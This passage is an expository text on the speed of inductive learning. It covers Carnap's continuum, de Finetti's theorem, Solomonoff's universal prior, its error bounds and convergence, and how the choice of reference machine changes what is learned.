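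Li suggests squaring the counts in Carnap's rule, or raising them to a power slightly above 1. With squares and λ = 2, the forecast after ten heads is 101/102, or 0.990, and an endless run of heads has a probability of about 0.19. Li says that the new rule violates the sufficientness postulate but still treats the order of observations as irrelevant. Order does matter under this rule, even though each forecast depends only on the counts. Multiplying the forecasts along a string gives head, head, tail a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, and head, tail, head a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Squaring the counts to speed up learning therefore also changes what the agent assumes about the coin.

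According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Zabell showed in 1996 that one can make a less drastic repair by removing the part of the sufficientness postulate that rules out universal laws. Johnson's proof then needs only a modest extension, and some of the priors it allows give laws a positive probability. Carnap could already have done this, without the more elaborate systems that later logicians developed for the purpose.

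### Where does an agent keep its confidence?

The first three agents in the coin table have exchangeable priors, meaning that rearranging a string never changes its probability. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) states in general form, applies to all such priors over infinite sequences. For a coin, it means that there is a distribution over biases such that the tosses are independent given the bias. The probability of a string with s heads and f tails is then the average of θ^s × (1−θ)^f over this distribution, where θ is the bias. The distribution and the stream prior determine each other. An agent with an exchangeable prior therefore behaves as if it had opinions about an unknown bias, even if it has opinions only about sequences of tosses.

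The mean of this distribution is the forecast for the first toss, and its spread determines what one toss can do. Under the theorem, P(1) is the average of θ and P(11) is the average of θ². Dividing the second by the first gives

forecast after one head = mean + variance / mean.

The variance is 1/12 for Beta(1,1), about 1/4,000 for Beta(500,500) and 0.16 for the magician's coin. With a mean of 1/2, the formula gives 0.667, 0.5005 and 0.82, as in the table. The formula holds after any history if we use the posterior mean and variance. So the agent's confidence in its forecast of 0.5 depends on the spread of the distribution, which the forecast doesn't show.

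A variance cannot be negative, so an agent with a prior of this kind never lowers its forecast of heads after seeing a head. The card player, however, lowers their forecast of red after seeing a red card. The order of the cards doesn't matter either, but de Finetti's representation requires a sequence that could go on forever, and the pack ends after 20 cards. The theorem doesn't apply to the rigged coin because the order of the flips matters. Ten heads followed by a tail has a probability of 1/1,024, twice that of a tail followed by ten heads. In both cases, the stream prior still determines what the agent will learn from the next observation, but no distribution over biases summarises it.

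The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended the idea to propositions that don't involve repeated trials. For any proposition A and any number p, he introduced a proposition Aₚ, which means roughly that the probability of A is p regardless of anything else one might learn. The agent's probability for A is the mean of its distribution over these propositions, and the width of the distribution shows how much new evidence could change that probability. Someone might give a probability of 1/2 both to a carefully examined penny landing heads and to life having once existed on Mars. A single discovery could settle the question about Mars, so its Aₚ distribution is much wider.

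In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) avoid assigning a probability to a probability, which may seem odd, by breaking the context of a problem down into "circumstances". They present this as a complement to de Finetti's approach, and in some cases an alternative. For the magician's coin, the circumstances could be which of two coins he took from his pocket. The agent is then uncertain about an ordinary fact, and each coin's bias is the probability of heads given that he took that coin.

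The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the word "resilience" for the stability of a probability under new evidence. One can measure it as 1 minus the largest change that any evidence in a chosen range would cause. If the range is all results of ten tosses, the forecast for the next toss has a resilience of 0.583 under Beta(1,1) and 0.995 under Beta(500,500). Resilience can depend heavily on the range. The forecast for the rigged coin has a resilience of 1 over nine tosses, but only 0.5 if we include a tenth.

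Resilience differs from the weight of evidence, John Maynard Keynes's term for how much relevant evidence someone has, regardless of which way it points. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce argued that greater weight typically makes a person's probabilities more stable, while the balance of the evidence is reflected in their values. This fits an agent that reached Beta(500,500) by watching 998 tosses. But a designer could give a new agent the same distribution before it had seen any tosses, and its forecasts would be just as stable, so stability alone doesn't show that an agent's confidence comes from evidence.

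### Are beliefs about certainty a second prior?

The commenter in the 2010 exchange distinguished two types of prior probability, "beliefs about the world" and "beliefs about the certainty of those beliefs". On this view, an agent that updates slowly has high certainty. The critic denied that the two were separate, because the kind of agent described here has one prior over its total sensory experience, and its beliefs about the world already determine how certain it is.

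We can test this with an agent that doesn't know how cautious to be, so it puts half its weight on Carnap's rule with λ = 2 and half on the rule with λ = 1000. This looks like a belief about certainty on top of a belief about the coin. Both rules give the first toss a probability of 1/2, so one head leaves their weights equal, and the forecast is the average of 0.667 and 0.5005, or about 0.584. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/11 under λ = 2 and about 1/979 under λ = 1000. The odds are then 89 to 1 in favour of λ = 2, and the forecast is 0.912. If the ten tosses had produced five heads and five tails, the more cautious rule, λ = 1000, would have ended up with about 73% of the weight.

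So this agent learns how fast to learn. But averaging the two Beta distributions gives a single distribution over biases, with a sharp peak at 1/2 on top of a flat base. An agent that started with this distribution, without λ, would make the same forecasts after every history, so the critic was right that there is only one prior. The commenter's description is still a convenient way to build a prior, and statisticians often build them in layers, but the agent averages over λ when it calculates the probabilities of strings.

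Some philosophers model an agent with a set of priors instead of a single one, a system called imprecise probabilities. In the same discussion, a philosophy student said that most epistemologists who reject probabilities as a model of belief would accept this weaker system. A set with every Carnap rule from λ = 2 to λ = 1000 gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on the first toss. After ten heads, it gives only a range, from 0.505 to 0.917. Without weights on the priors, the agent cannot average them into one forecast, so its doubt about λ is separate from its probabilities. Neither person in the argument about update speed was defending an agent of this kind.

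We can't measure an agent's learning speed by how fast the weights on its hypotheses change, because different sets of hypotheses can produce the same stream prior. An agent whose only hypothesis is Laplace's rule always makes the same forecasts as one that starts with its weight spread evenly over all possible biases of a coin, but the first never changes its weights, while the second changes them with every toss.

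## How fast does a universal learner learn?

The universal prior M covers every computable pattern and learns some far sooner than others, so no single number describes how quickly it learns, as Carnap's λ can for an agent learning about a coin. But M's total error on any given source has a limit that depends only on the weight M gives to that source.

### How much can M lose in total?

A forecaster's log loss at one step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and about 0.0145 bits if it was 0.99. By the chain rule, the losses over a history x add up to −log₂ M(x).

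Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality bounds this sum. M loses at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits more than any hypothesis μ on Levin's list, or K(μ) bits more with the weights 2^-K. The bound holds for strings of any length, whatever their source. But M is not the best forecaster for every stream. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a machine that only ever predicts 0 has no loss on the stream 000…, while M always has some.

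Suppose a 100-bit program prints the agent's whole observation stream. The hypothesis that the stream follows this program has no log loss, so M's total log loss is at most 100 bits, even if the stream never ends. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. M can give the true next bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times, and 0.99 or less at most 6,896 times. These errors all count toward the same 100-bit limit, which M would reach with a single forecast of 2^-100 for the true next bit.

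No forecaster could do much better on most streams of this complexity. For example, there are 2^100 streams that begin with any 100 bits and then continue with 0s forever. Any forecaster's probabilities for these beginnings add up to at most 1, so its average log loss over the streams is at least 100 bits. Hutter points out more generally that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

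The guarantee for M depends on adding up all the programs that fit the history. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* examines a forecaster that uses only the shortest one. It gives each string x the value m(x) = 2^-Km(x), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, and its forecast for a symbol a is m(xa) / m(x). If adding either 0 or 1 to the history leaves the length of the shortest program unchanged, it forecasts both bits with value 1. On some reasonable machines, it makes 2^64 − 2 errors on the stream 000… before it settles down. With M, the probabilities of the two continuations can't add up to more than 1, so a high forecast for the true bit means a low one for the other.

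### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If the source is partly random, like a biased coin, every forecaster's total log loss grows without limit. Solomonoff's theorem therefore compares M with a forecaster who knows the computable source μ and uses its probabilities.

The proof starts from the log-loss bound. On every history, M's extra loss over μ is at most K(μ) bits, so its average over the histories that μ generates is also at most K(μ). The chain rule splits this average into contributions from the separate steps. If the informed forecaster gives symbol a the probability μ(a|x) after history x, the expected extra loss at that step is

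Σ μ(a|x) × log₂(μ(a|x) / M(a|x)), summed over the possible symbols a.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, and it is never negative. Pinsker's inequality, as given in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025), says that the squared difference between the two probabilities is at most half the divergence, measured in natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, of these units. For example, if the true probability of a 0 is 0.5 and the agent's forecast is 0.6, the squared difference is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0204, half of which is 0.0102. The inequality still holds despite M's missing probability, which can only make the divergence larger.

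Adding up all the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Here E is the average over the histories that the source generates, and the sum covers every step of an endless stream. Hutter adds a constant to the bound to cover the difference between a mixture with weights 2^-K and the M defined by random programs. Without the constant, if the source has K(μ) = 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 34.7. On average, the agent is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,470 steps, and by 0.01 or more at no more than about 347,000. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

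The learner's total error is very unlikely to be far above the bound on its average. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) measure the error at each step by summing the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasters' probabilities. For a source of 100 bits, the expected total of these errors is at most 69.3. The probability that the total exceeds 69.3 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than 1 in 20,000 for c = 20.

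Someone who has to act on a forecast may care more about the number of wrong guesses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's bound doesn't satisfactorily limit how much more often the agent will be wrong than the informed forecaster if it always guesses the symbol it considers more likely. The paper gives separate bounds for this. A later version by Hutter states that the square roots of the two expected numbers of wrong guesses differ by at most √(2 ln 2 × K(μ)), which is 11.8 for a source of 100 bits. If the informed forecaster expects to be wrong 10,000 times, M should be wrong at most about 12,500 times. If the informed forecaster expects to be wrong a million times, M should be wrong at most about 2.4% more often.

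For many sources, the excess is much smaller than this. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and K(μ) is still 100 bits. The agent guesses worse than the informed forecaster only when its forecast for heads is below 1/2, an error of more than 0.4. The total squared error of 34.7 allows about 217 such steps on average, and each adds 0.8 to the expected number of wrong guesses. So the agent makes at most about 173 extra wrong guesses on average, however many times someone tosses the coin. The general bound is weaker because it also has to cover coins that are almost fair, where a tiny error in the forecast can change the guess.

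### Laplace's rule on a run of 1s

Laplace's rule assigns a run of n 1s a probability of 1/(n + 1), so its total log loss on the run is log₂(n + 1). The forecasts keep improving, but the total loss still grows without limit.

On the same stream, M's loss never exceeds the length of the shortest program that prints 1s forever. If that program is 10 bits long on the reference machine, this bound is lower than the loss of Laplace's rule after the first 1,023 symbols. On shorter runs, M may do worse than Laplace's rule.

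A bounded loss doesn't require a universal prior. The prior from the raven example puts half its weight on the strict law (here "always 1") and half on Laplace's prior. Hutter calculates that it gives a sequence of n 1s the probability (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)), which is always above 1/2.

| Number of 1s | Log loss of Laplace's rule | Log loss with half the weight on "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
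| 10 | 3.46 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | just under 1 |

The chance of a 0 after n 1s also falls much faster, as 1/(n + 2)² instead of 1/(n + 2). Like M, but unlike Laplace's prior, this prior puts some weight on a bias of exactly 1.

The same difference appears with less extreme coins. If the bias is strictly between 0 and 1, a prior that spreads its weight smoothly over all biases has an extra log loss that grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. For a bias of 2/3, Laplace's rule has an expected extra loss of about 9 bits after a million tosses. M's extra loss never exceeds K(μ), but if K(μ) is 20 bits, the loss from Laplace's rule only reaches that bound after about four trillion tosses. In practice, someone who knows that they are watching a coin has little to gain from M. M's advantage is that it also works if the stream is not a series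 of coin tosses.

### When do the errors come?

A limit on M's total error doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Suppose a stream repeats a patternless block of 80 bits forever. The agent loses about one bit per step during the first block and very little afterwards. Now suppose another stream is a trillion 1s followed by 0s forever. Its program is much shorter, because "a trillion" has a short description, so the limit on its total error is lower. But after the first few 1s, the agent will forecast 1s with great confidence for a very long time, then be wrong when the first 0 arrives.

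Such delays can be extreme. The largest number that a k-bit program can specify grows faster than any computable function of k, and a program can change its output at a time given by such a number. Knowing that a source has a complexity of 100 bits therefore gives no practical limit on when the agent will make its last bad forecast. Hutter (2003) also warns in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that convergence with probability 1 does not by itself guarantee any particular speed.

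A finite total limits how often the agent can be wrong late in the stream. If a program of 100 bits prints the stream, the shortfalls 1 − M(true bit) add up to at most 69.3. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the shortfall at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. So the forecast at a randomly chosen late step is very probably good, but the agent can't rule out a bad one at any particular step.

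### Surprises at simple times

Hutter found limits for single steps as well. Suppose a computable stream has followed its pattern for n − 1 symbols. The probability that M gives to a wrong symbol at step n lies between

2^-K(n) and 2^(2Km − K(n)),

where Km is now the length of the shortest program that prints the first n symbols. Both limits hold only up to constant factors.

To derive the lower limit, we put a fixed instruction in front of every program that prints the history. The instruction runs the program until it has printed n − 1 symbols, then prints the wrong symbol and stops. It has to contain n, so it takes K(n) bits plus a constant. Adding it multiplies each program's probability by about 2^-K(n), so the history followed by the wrong symbol has at least about that fraction of the history's probability.

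The upper limit comes from the events "the stream departs from the pattern for the first time at step n", one for each n. At most one of them can happen, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. Someone with the program for the pattern could use these probabilities to build a code for the numbers n, with shorter codes for likelier departures. K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, so the probability of a departure at step n under M can't be much more than 2^-K(n). The allowance of 2Km bits accounts for including the program in the code and for the history itself, which may have had a low probability.

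The stream 111… has a very short program, so the two limits are nearly equal. The table gives estimates of M's probability of a 0 after different numbers of 1s, ignoring constant factors. The estimates apply the earlier upper bound on K(n) to the exponent for powers of two, and to the number itself for typical numbers of the same size.

| Number of 1s so far | M, exactly this number | M, a typical number of similar size | Laplace's rule, either |
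|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (1,024) | 1 in 110 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 1 in 370 | 1 in 420 million | 1 in a million |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | 1 in a trillion |

After a typical number of 1s, M assigns a higher probability than Laplace's rule does to the run continuing. When the number of 1s is a power of two, M assigns a much lower probability than Laplace's rule does. Constant factors could change all the figures for M, but as the numbers grow, the gap between its figures for simple and typical numbers eventually exceeds any constant factor.

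For more complicated streams, the upper limit has almost no practical value. If the shortest program has 100 bits, the limit is 2^(200 − K(n)), which is above 1 until K(n) exceeds 200. Any n with fewer than about 185 binary digits has a complexity below 200, so the limit gives no information about the first 2^185 steps. Hutter calls these bounds weak and reports that they are essentially the only single-step bounds he could derive for M. For sources known to be coins or dice, he states a better result, in which the expected error at step n is at most proportional to the complexity of the bias divided by n. That bound applies only to a mixture containing only such sources, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the tosses are independent.

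### Random streams on which the forecasts never settle

Solomonoff's theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. For a fair coin, one exception is an endless run of heads, on which M's probability of heads approaches 1 while the informed forecaster's stays at 1/2. M's prediction is sensible, because such a run doesn't look random. One might hope that M converges on every stream that does look random.

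The mathematician Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a random stream in 1966. A stream is Martin-Löf random for a source μ if it passes every test for regularities that an algorithm could carry out. Equivalently, M's probability for a beginning of the stream never exceeds μ's by more than some fixed factor. Streams generated by μ have this property with probability 1.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that at least some universal priors fail to converge on such a stream. They use a universal prior M to construct the stream bit by bit. Bit n is 0 if M assigns the resulting n-bit string a probability of at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise. M therefore never assigns a beginning of the stream a higher probability than a fair coin does, so the stream is random for the fair coin.

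The hypothesis ν spreads probability like a fair coin over all the streams that come before the constructed stream in alphabetical order, and gives none to those that come after it. An algorithm can approximate ν from below, so ν is on Levin's list. Wherever the constructed stream has a 0, ν gives that 0 probability 1, because a 1 there would lead to a stream later in the order. A mixture with 8/9 of its weight on ν and 1/9 on M is also a universal prior. At every 0 that comes just before a 1, this mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the fair coin gives it 1/2. Such 0s make up a non-vanishing fraction of the steps, so the forecasts never converge.

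The log-loss bound still holds on this stream. The mixture's probability for each beginning of the stream stays within a constant factor of the coin's, so losses elsewhere must offset its gains over the coin at these 0s. Two forecasters can have nearly equal total log loss and still disagree forever. Solomonoff's proof gets from log loss to convergence by averaging over the streams the source might produce, so it doesn't establish convergence on any particular stream.

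This failure depends on M being incomputable. If a computable forecaster dominates a computable source, its forecasts converge to the source's on every stream that is Martin-Löf random for that source. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a non-universal forecaster W whose forecasts converge to those of every computable source on all of that source's random streams. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the speed of W's convergence as a major open problem and leaves open whether some universal prior avoids the failure.

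Guarantees for every random stream can be much weaker than guarantees on average. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proves a limit on the total squared error of a forecaster other than M along individual random streams. The limit grows exponentially with the complexity of the source. For a complexity of 100 bits, it is around 10^47 (ignoring constant factors) even for the most typical streams, while the limit on M's average total is 34.7. The 10^47 figure is only an upper limit, so the real errors may be far smaller.

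The exceptional stream is not a serious problem for an agent that uses M. Every computable source produces it with probability zero, and anyone presenting it to the agent would have to calculate M exactly.

### Can anyone compute when the forecasts will be accurate?

A rate of convergence is a function that gives, for each margin of error, a time after which an agent's forecasts stay within that margin. The rate is computable if an algorithm can calculate these times. For example, Laplace's rule has a computable rate on the stream 111…, because after 2^k 1s, the probability it assigns to the next symbol being 0 stays below 2^-k.

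M has no computable rate of convergence, even on this stream. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every k, a number of 1s after which M's probability of a 0 stays below 2^-k. The algorithm and k together would describe this number, so its complexity would be at most about 2 log₂ k plus a constant. By the lower limit for single steps, M's probability of a 0 at that point would then be at least a constant times 1/k². For large k, this is far more than 2^-k, so no such algorithm exists. The lower limit holds after any history, so the same argument applies to every computable stream.

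On an endless run of 1s, we can compute, for any margin of error, a time after which the predictions of Laplace's rule stay within that margin, but the rule's total loss grows without limit. M's total loss is bounded, but no algorithm can compute such a time for every margin. The prior that puts half its weight on "always 1" has both a bounded total loss and computable times, so the two properties are compatible.

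Computable priors have their own difficulties, which *Algorithmic randomness, effective disintegrations, and rates of convergence to the truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) investigates. It starts from a theorem of Paul Lévy. If an agent keeps updating its estimate of some quantity that depends on the whole stream, the estimate converges to the true value with probability 1 according to the agent's own prior. For example, suppose an agent believes the stream comes from a fair coin, divides it into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on, and estimates the probability that some block consists only of 1s. If none of the first n blocks does, the probability that a later one will is below 2^-n, or 1/1,024 after ten blocks, so in this example the agent has a computable rate of convergence.

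The general results apply to quantities that an algorithm can approximate from below. If the quantity's prior average is also computable, the agent's estimates converge on every stream that is Schnorr random for its prior, a condition somewhat weaker than Martin-Löf randomness. An algorithm with access to the whole stream can then compute a rate of convergence. Some random streams have a rate that is computable without access to the stream. These are the "computably dominated" streams, for which every function computable from the stream eventually stays below some function computable without it.

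Huttegger and colleagues find this result optimistic because it shows that randomness is compatible with an effective way to tell how close one is to the truth. But a fair coin produces a computably dominated stream with probability zero, so the optimism needs some caution. It is an open question whether the remaining random streams also have computable rates.

If a quantity's average under the prior only has to be finite, and need not be computable, the agent's estimates of it may have no computable rate of convergence. Huttegger and colleagues construct a case where this happens for every stream in the relevant class of random streams. Their proof builds the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, into the quantity. So even with a computable prior, an agent may be unable to compute when its estimates will be accurate.

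### How much error is still to come?

The total bound counts errors from the first symbol on, but an agent with a long history may have most of them behind it. Hutter reports a bound on the expected future error, which is at most

(K(μ | history) + K(n)) × ln 2,

plus a constant. K(μ | history) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the source when the history is available as an extra input, and n is the length of the history. In his example, each observation is a picture with a complexity of about a million bits, and every picture is the same. The total bound allows almost a million errors. After one picture, however, the instruction "repeat this" specifies the source, so the bound on the errors still to come shrinks to a small constant.

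The agent can't determine this number from its history. K is incomputable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that no algorithm can find the best bound of this kind. Finding a 100-bit program that reproduces the history doesn't help either, because the true source may be a slightly longer program that matches the history so far but later behaves differently.

Solomonoff's theorem expresses learning speed as a bound on the agent's total error, which the complexity of the source on the reference machine sets in advance. The source also determines when the errors occur. The derivation used only the source's prior weight and ordinary conditioning, so to get a smaller bound for some source, an agent would have to start with a prior that gave that source more weight.

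## How much does the choice of reference machine change what is learned, and when?

The bounds on M's error depend on K(μ), the complexity of the source, and K depends on the reference machine. By choosing a different machine, an agent's designer can therefore change which sources the agent learns quickly. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes the machine as a "free parameter" in what is meant to be a formal version of Occam's razor.

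### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines. Because U is universal, some program makes it read a program for V and do whatever V would do. If this translator has c bits, every V-program of ℓ bits becomes a U-program of c + ℓ bits, so K on U is at most c bits larger than K on V. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. If c is the length of the longer translator, then

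|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. The same translators add c bits to the front of a program, which multiplies its probability by 2^-c, so M_U(x) is at least 2^-c × M_V(x), and M_V(x) is at least 2^-c × M_U(x). The total log losses of two agents that use U and V therefore differ by at most c bits on any history, however long.

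Sterkenburg points out that, for two fixed machines, the n-th roots of the two probabilities, which are the geometric means of the two agents' forecasts, converge as the stream continues. If c is 300, these means differ by a factor of at most 1.0002 after a million symbols.

The commenter who argued in 2010 that starting probabilities hardly matter quoted the computer scientist Shane Legg in support. Legg argued that many simple Turing machines can simulate each other with a few hundred bits of input, so changing the machine adds at most a few hundred bits to the convergence bound. For example, if a source takes 100 bits to describe on one machine and the simulation takes 300 bits of input, the source takes at most 400 bits on the other machine. The limit on the expected total squared error then rises from 34.7 to 138.6. Legg concluded that the choice of machine matters only for very small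 data sets. A single picture from the robot's camera has 80,000 bits, so even a minute of ordinary experience is a large data set by this standard.

Legg's argument assumes a machine so simple that nobody could hide much information in it. The argument also applies only to comparisons between universal priors. As the critic in that discussion replied, it doesn't support the commenter's broader claim that almost any reasonable prior would do.

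### A machine for almost any set of forecasts

The same commenter also observed that changing the reference machine can give all strings up to some enormous length any probabilities that don't add up to more than 1, which is true up to a tiny error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a weighted average of a universal prior and any hypothesis on the list is again a universal prior, provided the original prior's share is a positive fraction, however small. By the theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, some reference machine produces exactly this average.

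For example, one universal prior is a weighted average that gives a weight of 2^-1020 to an ordinary universal prior and the rest to a fair coin. The coin gives every string of up to 1,000 bits a probability of at least 2^-1000, and the ordinary universal prior adds at most 2^-1020. The average therefore agrees with the coin to about one part in a million on all these strings, so an agent that uses it learns almost nothing from its first 1,000 bits.

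A reference machine can also make an agent expect the opposite of what it has seen. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares the stream of endless 0s with the stream of ten 0s followed by endless 1s. The first has the shorter program in Python, but the second has the shorter program on a machine that Neth calls "gruesome". After seeing ten 0s, an agent using that machine may expect a 1.

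We can extend Neth's example so that the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the prior gives the hypothesis "n 0s, then 1s forever" a weight of about 2/3 × 3^-n for every n from zero up, and gives "0s forever" a weight of 2^-300. (A much smaller share goes to an ordinary universal prior.) On a stream of 0s, each new 0 rules out the heaviest remaining hypothesis, but the next heaviest then has about two thirds of the remaining weight. The agent therefore considers a 1 more likely than a 0 at each of the first 189 steps, and is wrong every time. It loses about 1.6 bits at each of these steps, until its total loss approaches 300 bits, the limit set by the weight of "0s forever".

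Requiring the reference machine to be simple doesn't settle the choice, because a machine's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Müller tried to avoid this by considering how easily universal machines simulate each other. A random process would move from machine to machine, favouring those with short translators, and the share of time it spent on each machine would be that machine's weight. Leike and Hutter report that this process has no stationary distribution, so the method gives no such weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that requiring short translators to and from a standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine.

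### Slow learning from a universal prior

The effect on learning speed is easiest to calculate with a prior that gives "all ones" a weight of 2^-c and almost everything else to a fair coin. To make the prior universal, we also give a share of 2^-2c to an ordinary universal prior, which we can ignore for now. After n ones, the likelihood of "all ones" is 1 and that of the coin is 2^-n. The odds in favour of "all ones" are therefore

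2^-c / 2^-n = 2^(n−c),

apart from a negligible correction. They become even after c ones, so with c = 10 the agent needs about ten observations and with c = 1,000 it needs about 1,000. The table compares the second case with the Beta(500,500) prior, which treats the stream as tosses of a coin whose bias is probably close to 1/2.

| Number of 1s so far | Forecast of a 1 with 2^-1000 on "all ones" | Forecast of a 1 with Beta(500,500) |
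|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 990 | 0.5005 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,010 | 0.9995 | 0.751 |
| 2,000 | practically 1 | 0.833 |

The first agent's odds double with every 1, but they start so low that its forecast doesn't visibly change for more than 900 observations, and it seems unable to learn. Then, within about twenty observations, it becomes nearly certain. Both agents forecast 0.75 after 1,000 ones, but their next ten forecasts are very different.

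All of this is consistent with the convergence bound, which allows a total log loss of about 1,000 bits because the shortest program that prints 1s forever on this agent's reference machine has about 1,000 bits. It is also consistent with Legg's claim, which was about simple machines with a c of a few hundred. But it shows that "very small" has no meaning until we know c and how quickly observations arrive. A robot's camera delivers 1,000 bits in a fraction of a picture, but someone who records one bit a day about the weather needs almost three years.

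The constant slows an agent's learning only once, however many patterns it has to learn. Suppose the agent with c = 1,000 sees 3,000 ones and then an alternating pattern. The first 0 rules out "all ones". The coin gave the first 3,000 symbols a probability of 2^-3000. The ordinary universal prior started with a share of 2^-2000 but gave those symbols a much higher probability, so it now outweighs the coin by a factor of more than 2^900. After that, the agent learns new patterns about as fast as one that started with the ordinary prior.

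### Do observations swamp the prior?

The commenter claimed that data soon outweigh an agent's priors. This is true when comparing the hypotheses "all ones" and "fair coin", because they assign different probabilities to each symbol, so every observation changes the odds between them.

The hypotheses "ones forever" and "ones until step 1,000,000, then zeros" both give probability 1 to the same first million symbols, so seeing any of those symbols cannot change the odds between them. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of "ones forever" before the first observation, they are still 1,000 to 1 after a million ones. The agent's confidence that the next symbol will be a 1 then depends on the odds it started with. An agent with the opposite prior odds would be just as confident in a 0 after the same million symbols.

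This can happen even when the translators are short. Let U be an ordinary machine on which the program for endless 1s has ten bits. Let V be a machine whose prior gives half its weight to "ones until step 1,000,000, then zeros" and the other half to U's prior. V can simulate U with one extra bit, and U can simulate V with a program of perhaps 50 bits. After a million ones, the agent using V assigns a probability of up to 0.999 to a 0 coming next, while the agent using U assigns it almost none. If another 1 arrives, the agent using V incurs a log loss of up to ten bits on that step. Moving the switch to step one trillion would make the translator only slightly longer.

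Legg wrote that with a different machine, the predictor needs just a few more bytes of data before its forecasts are essentially optimal. This claim is stronger than the theorem he relied on, which limits the total extra loss but not when it occurs. With U and V, most of the difference comes after the first million symbols. On a simple machine, a sudden change at step 1,000,001 is improbable, and most people would agree. But that forecast comes from the agent's prior, because its observations fit a change and no change equally well.

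### Do universal priors converge to each other?

If a computable source generates the stream, the forecasts of any two universal priors converge to the source's forecasts with probability 1, and therefore to each other. Neth uses a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that covers the whole future of the stream. It applies to two agents who observe the same stream and whose probability measures give positive probability to exactly the same events. Each agent is certain in advance that the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, will shrink to zero. Neth applies the theorem to universal priors because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other.

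The distance can stay large for a long time while the agents agree about the next symbol. After 1,000 ones, the agents with U and V both expect another 1, but they disagree almost completely about symbol 1,000,001.

Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg modifies an earlier construction to show that universal predictors from different machines fail to converge to each other on some streams. In the 2026 chapter, he states that such a stream exists for every pair of these predictors. Like the stream that Hutter and Muchnik constructed, these streams have probability zero under every computable source.

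### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the universal prior is arbitrary, because it depends on the reference machine, and useless, because no computer can calculate it. Defenders reply to the first objection that predictions based on different reference machines converge as observations accumulate, and to the second that computers can approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that these replies don't work together, because computable approximations do not always converge to each other.

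An approximation that someone can use for inference has to be a computable probability measure, and by Putnam's argument any such measure gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations may each give positive probability to a stream that the other rules out. In that case, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply.

Two computable priors can disagree more as they are updated on the same evidence. Laplace's rule gives the endless stream 101010… probability zero. Suppose a second prior gives half its weight to this stream and half to Laplace's rule. If the stream does alternate, the second prior predicts each next symbol with near certainty, while forecasts from Laplace's rule stay close to 1/2. The second prior's probability that the alternation will continue forever approaches 1, but under Laplace's rule it remains zero, so the total variation distance between them approaches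 its maximum. The second prior gave this growing disagreement a probability of at least 1/2 from the start. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it also gives positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

Defenders could reply that the agent's real beliefs are those of the incomputable prior, and that approximations are only tools for working them out. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent, whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, can have an incomputable prior.

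Letting the agent search for longer as its history grows doesn't help, because any computable rule for when to stop leaves the agent open to Putnam's argument. A more promising reply is to limit the streams on which the approximations have to agree. Suppose two approximations both give positive weight to every program that prints each symbol within a generous time limit. Both will learn any stream that such a program prints, so they converge to each other on those streams. Any stream they miss takes longer than the limit to compute. This may be enough in practice, but it assumes that the world is quick to compute, which is more than the universal prior was supposed to assume. Neth similarly argues that under any rule that forces approximations to agree, they would all have to exclude the same computable streams in advance.

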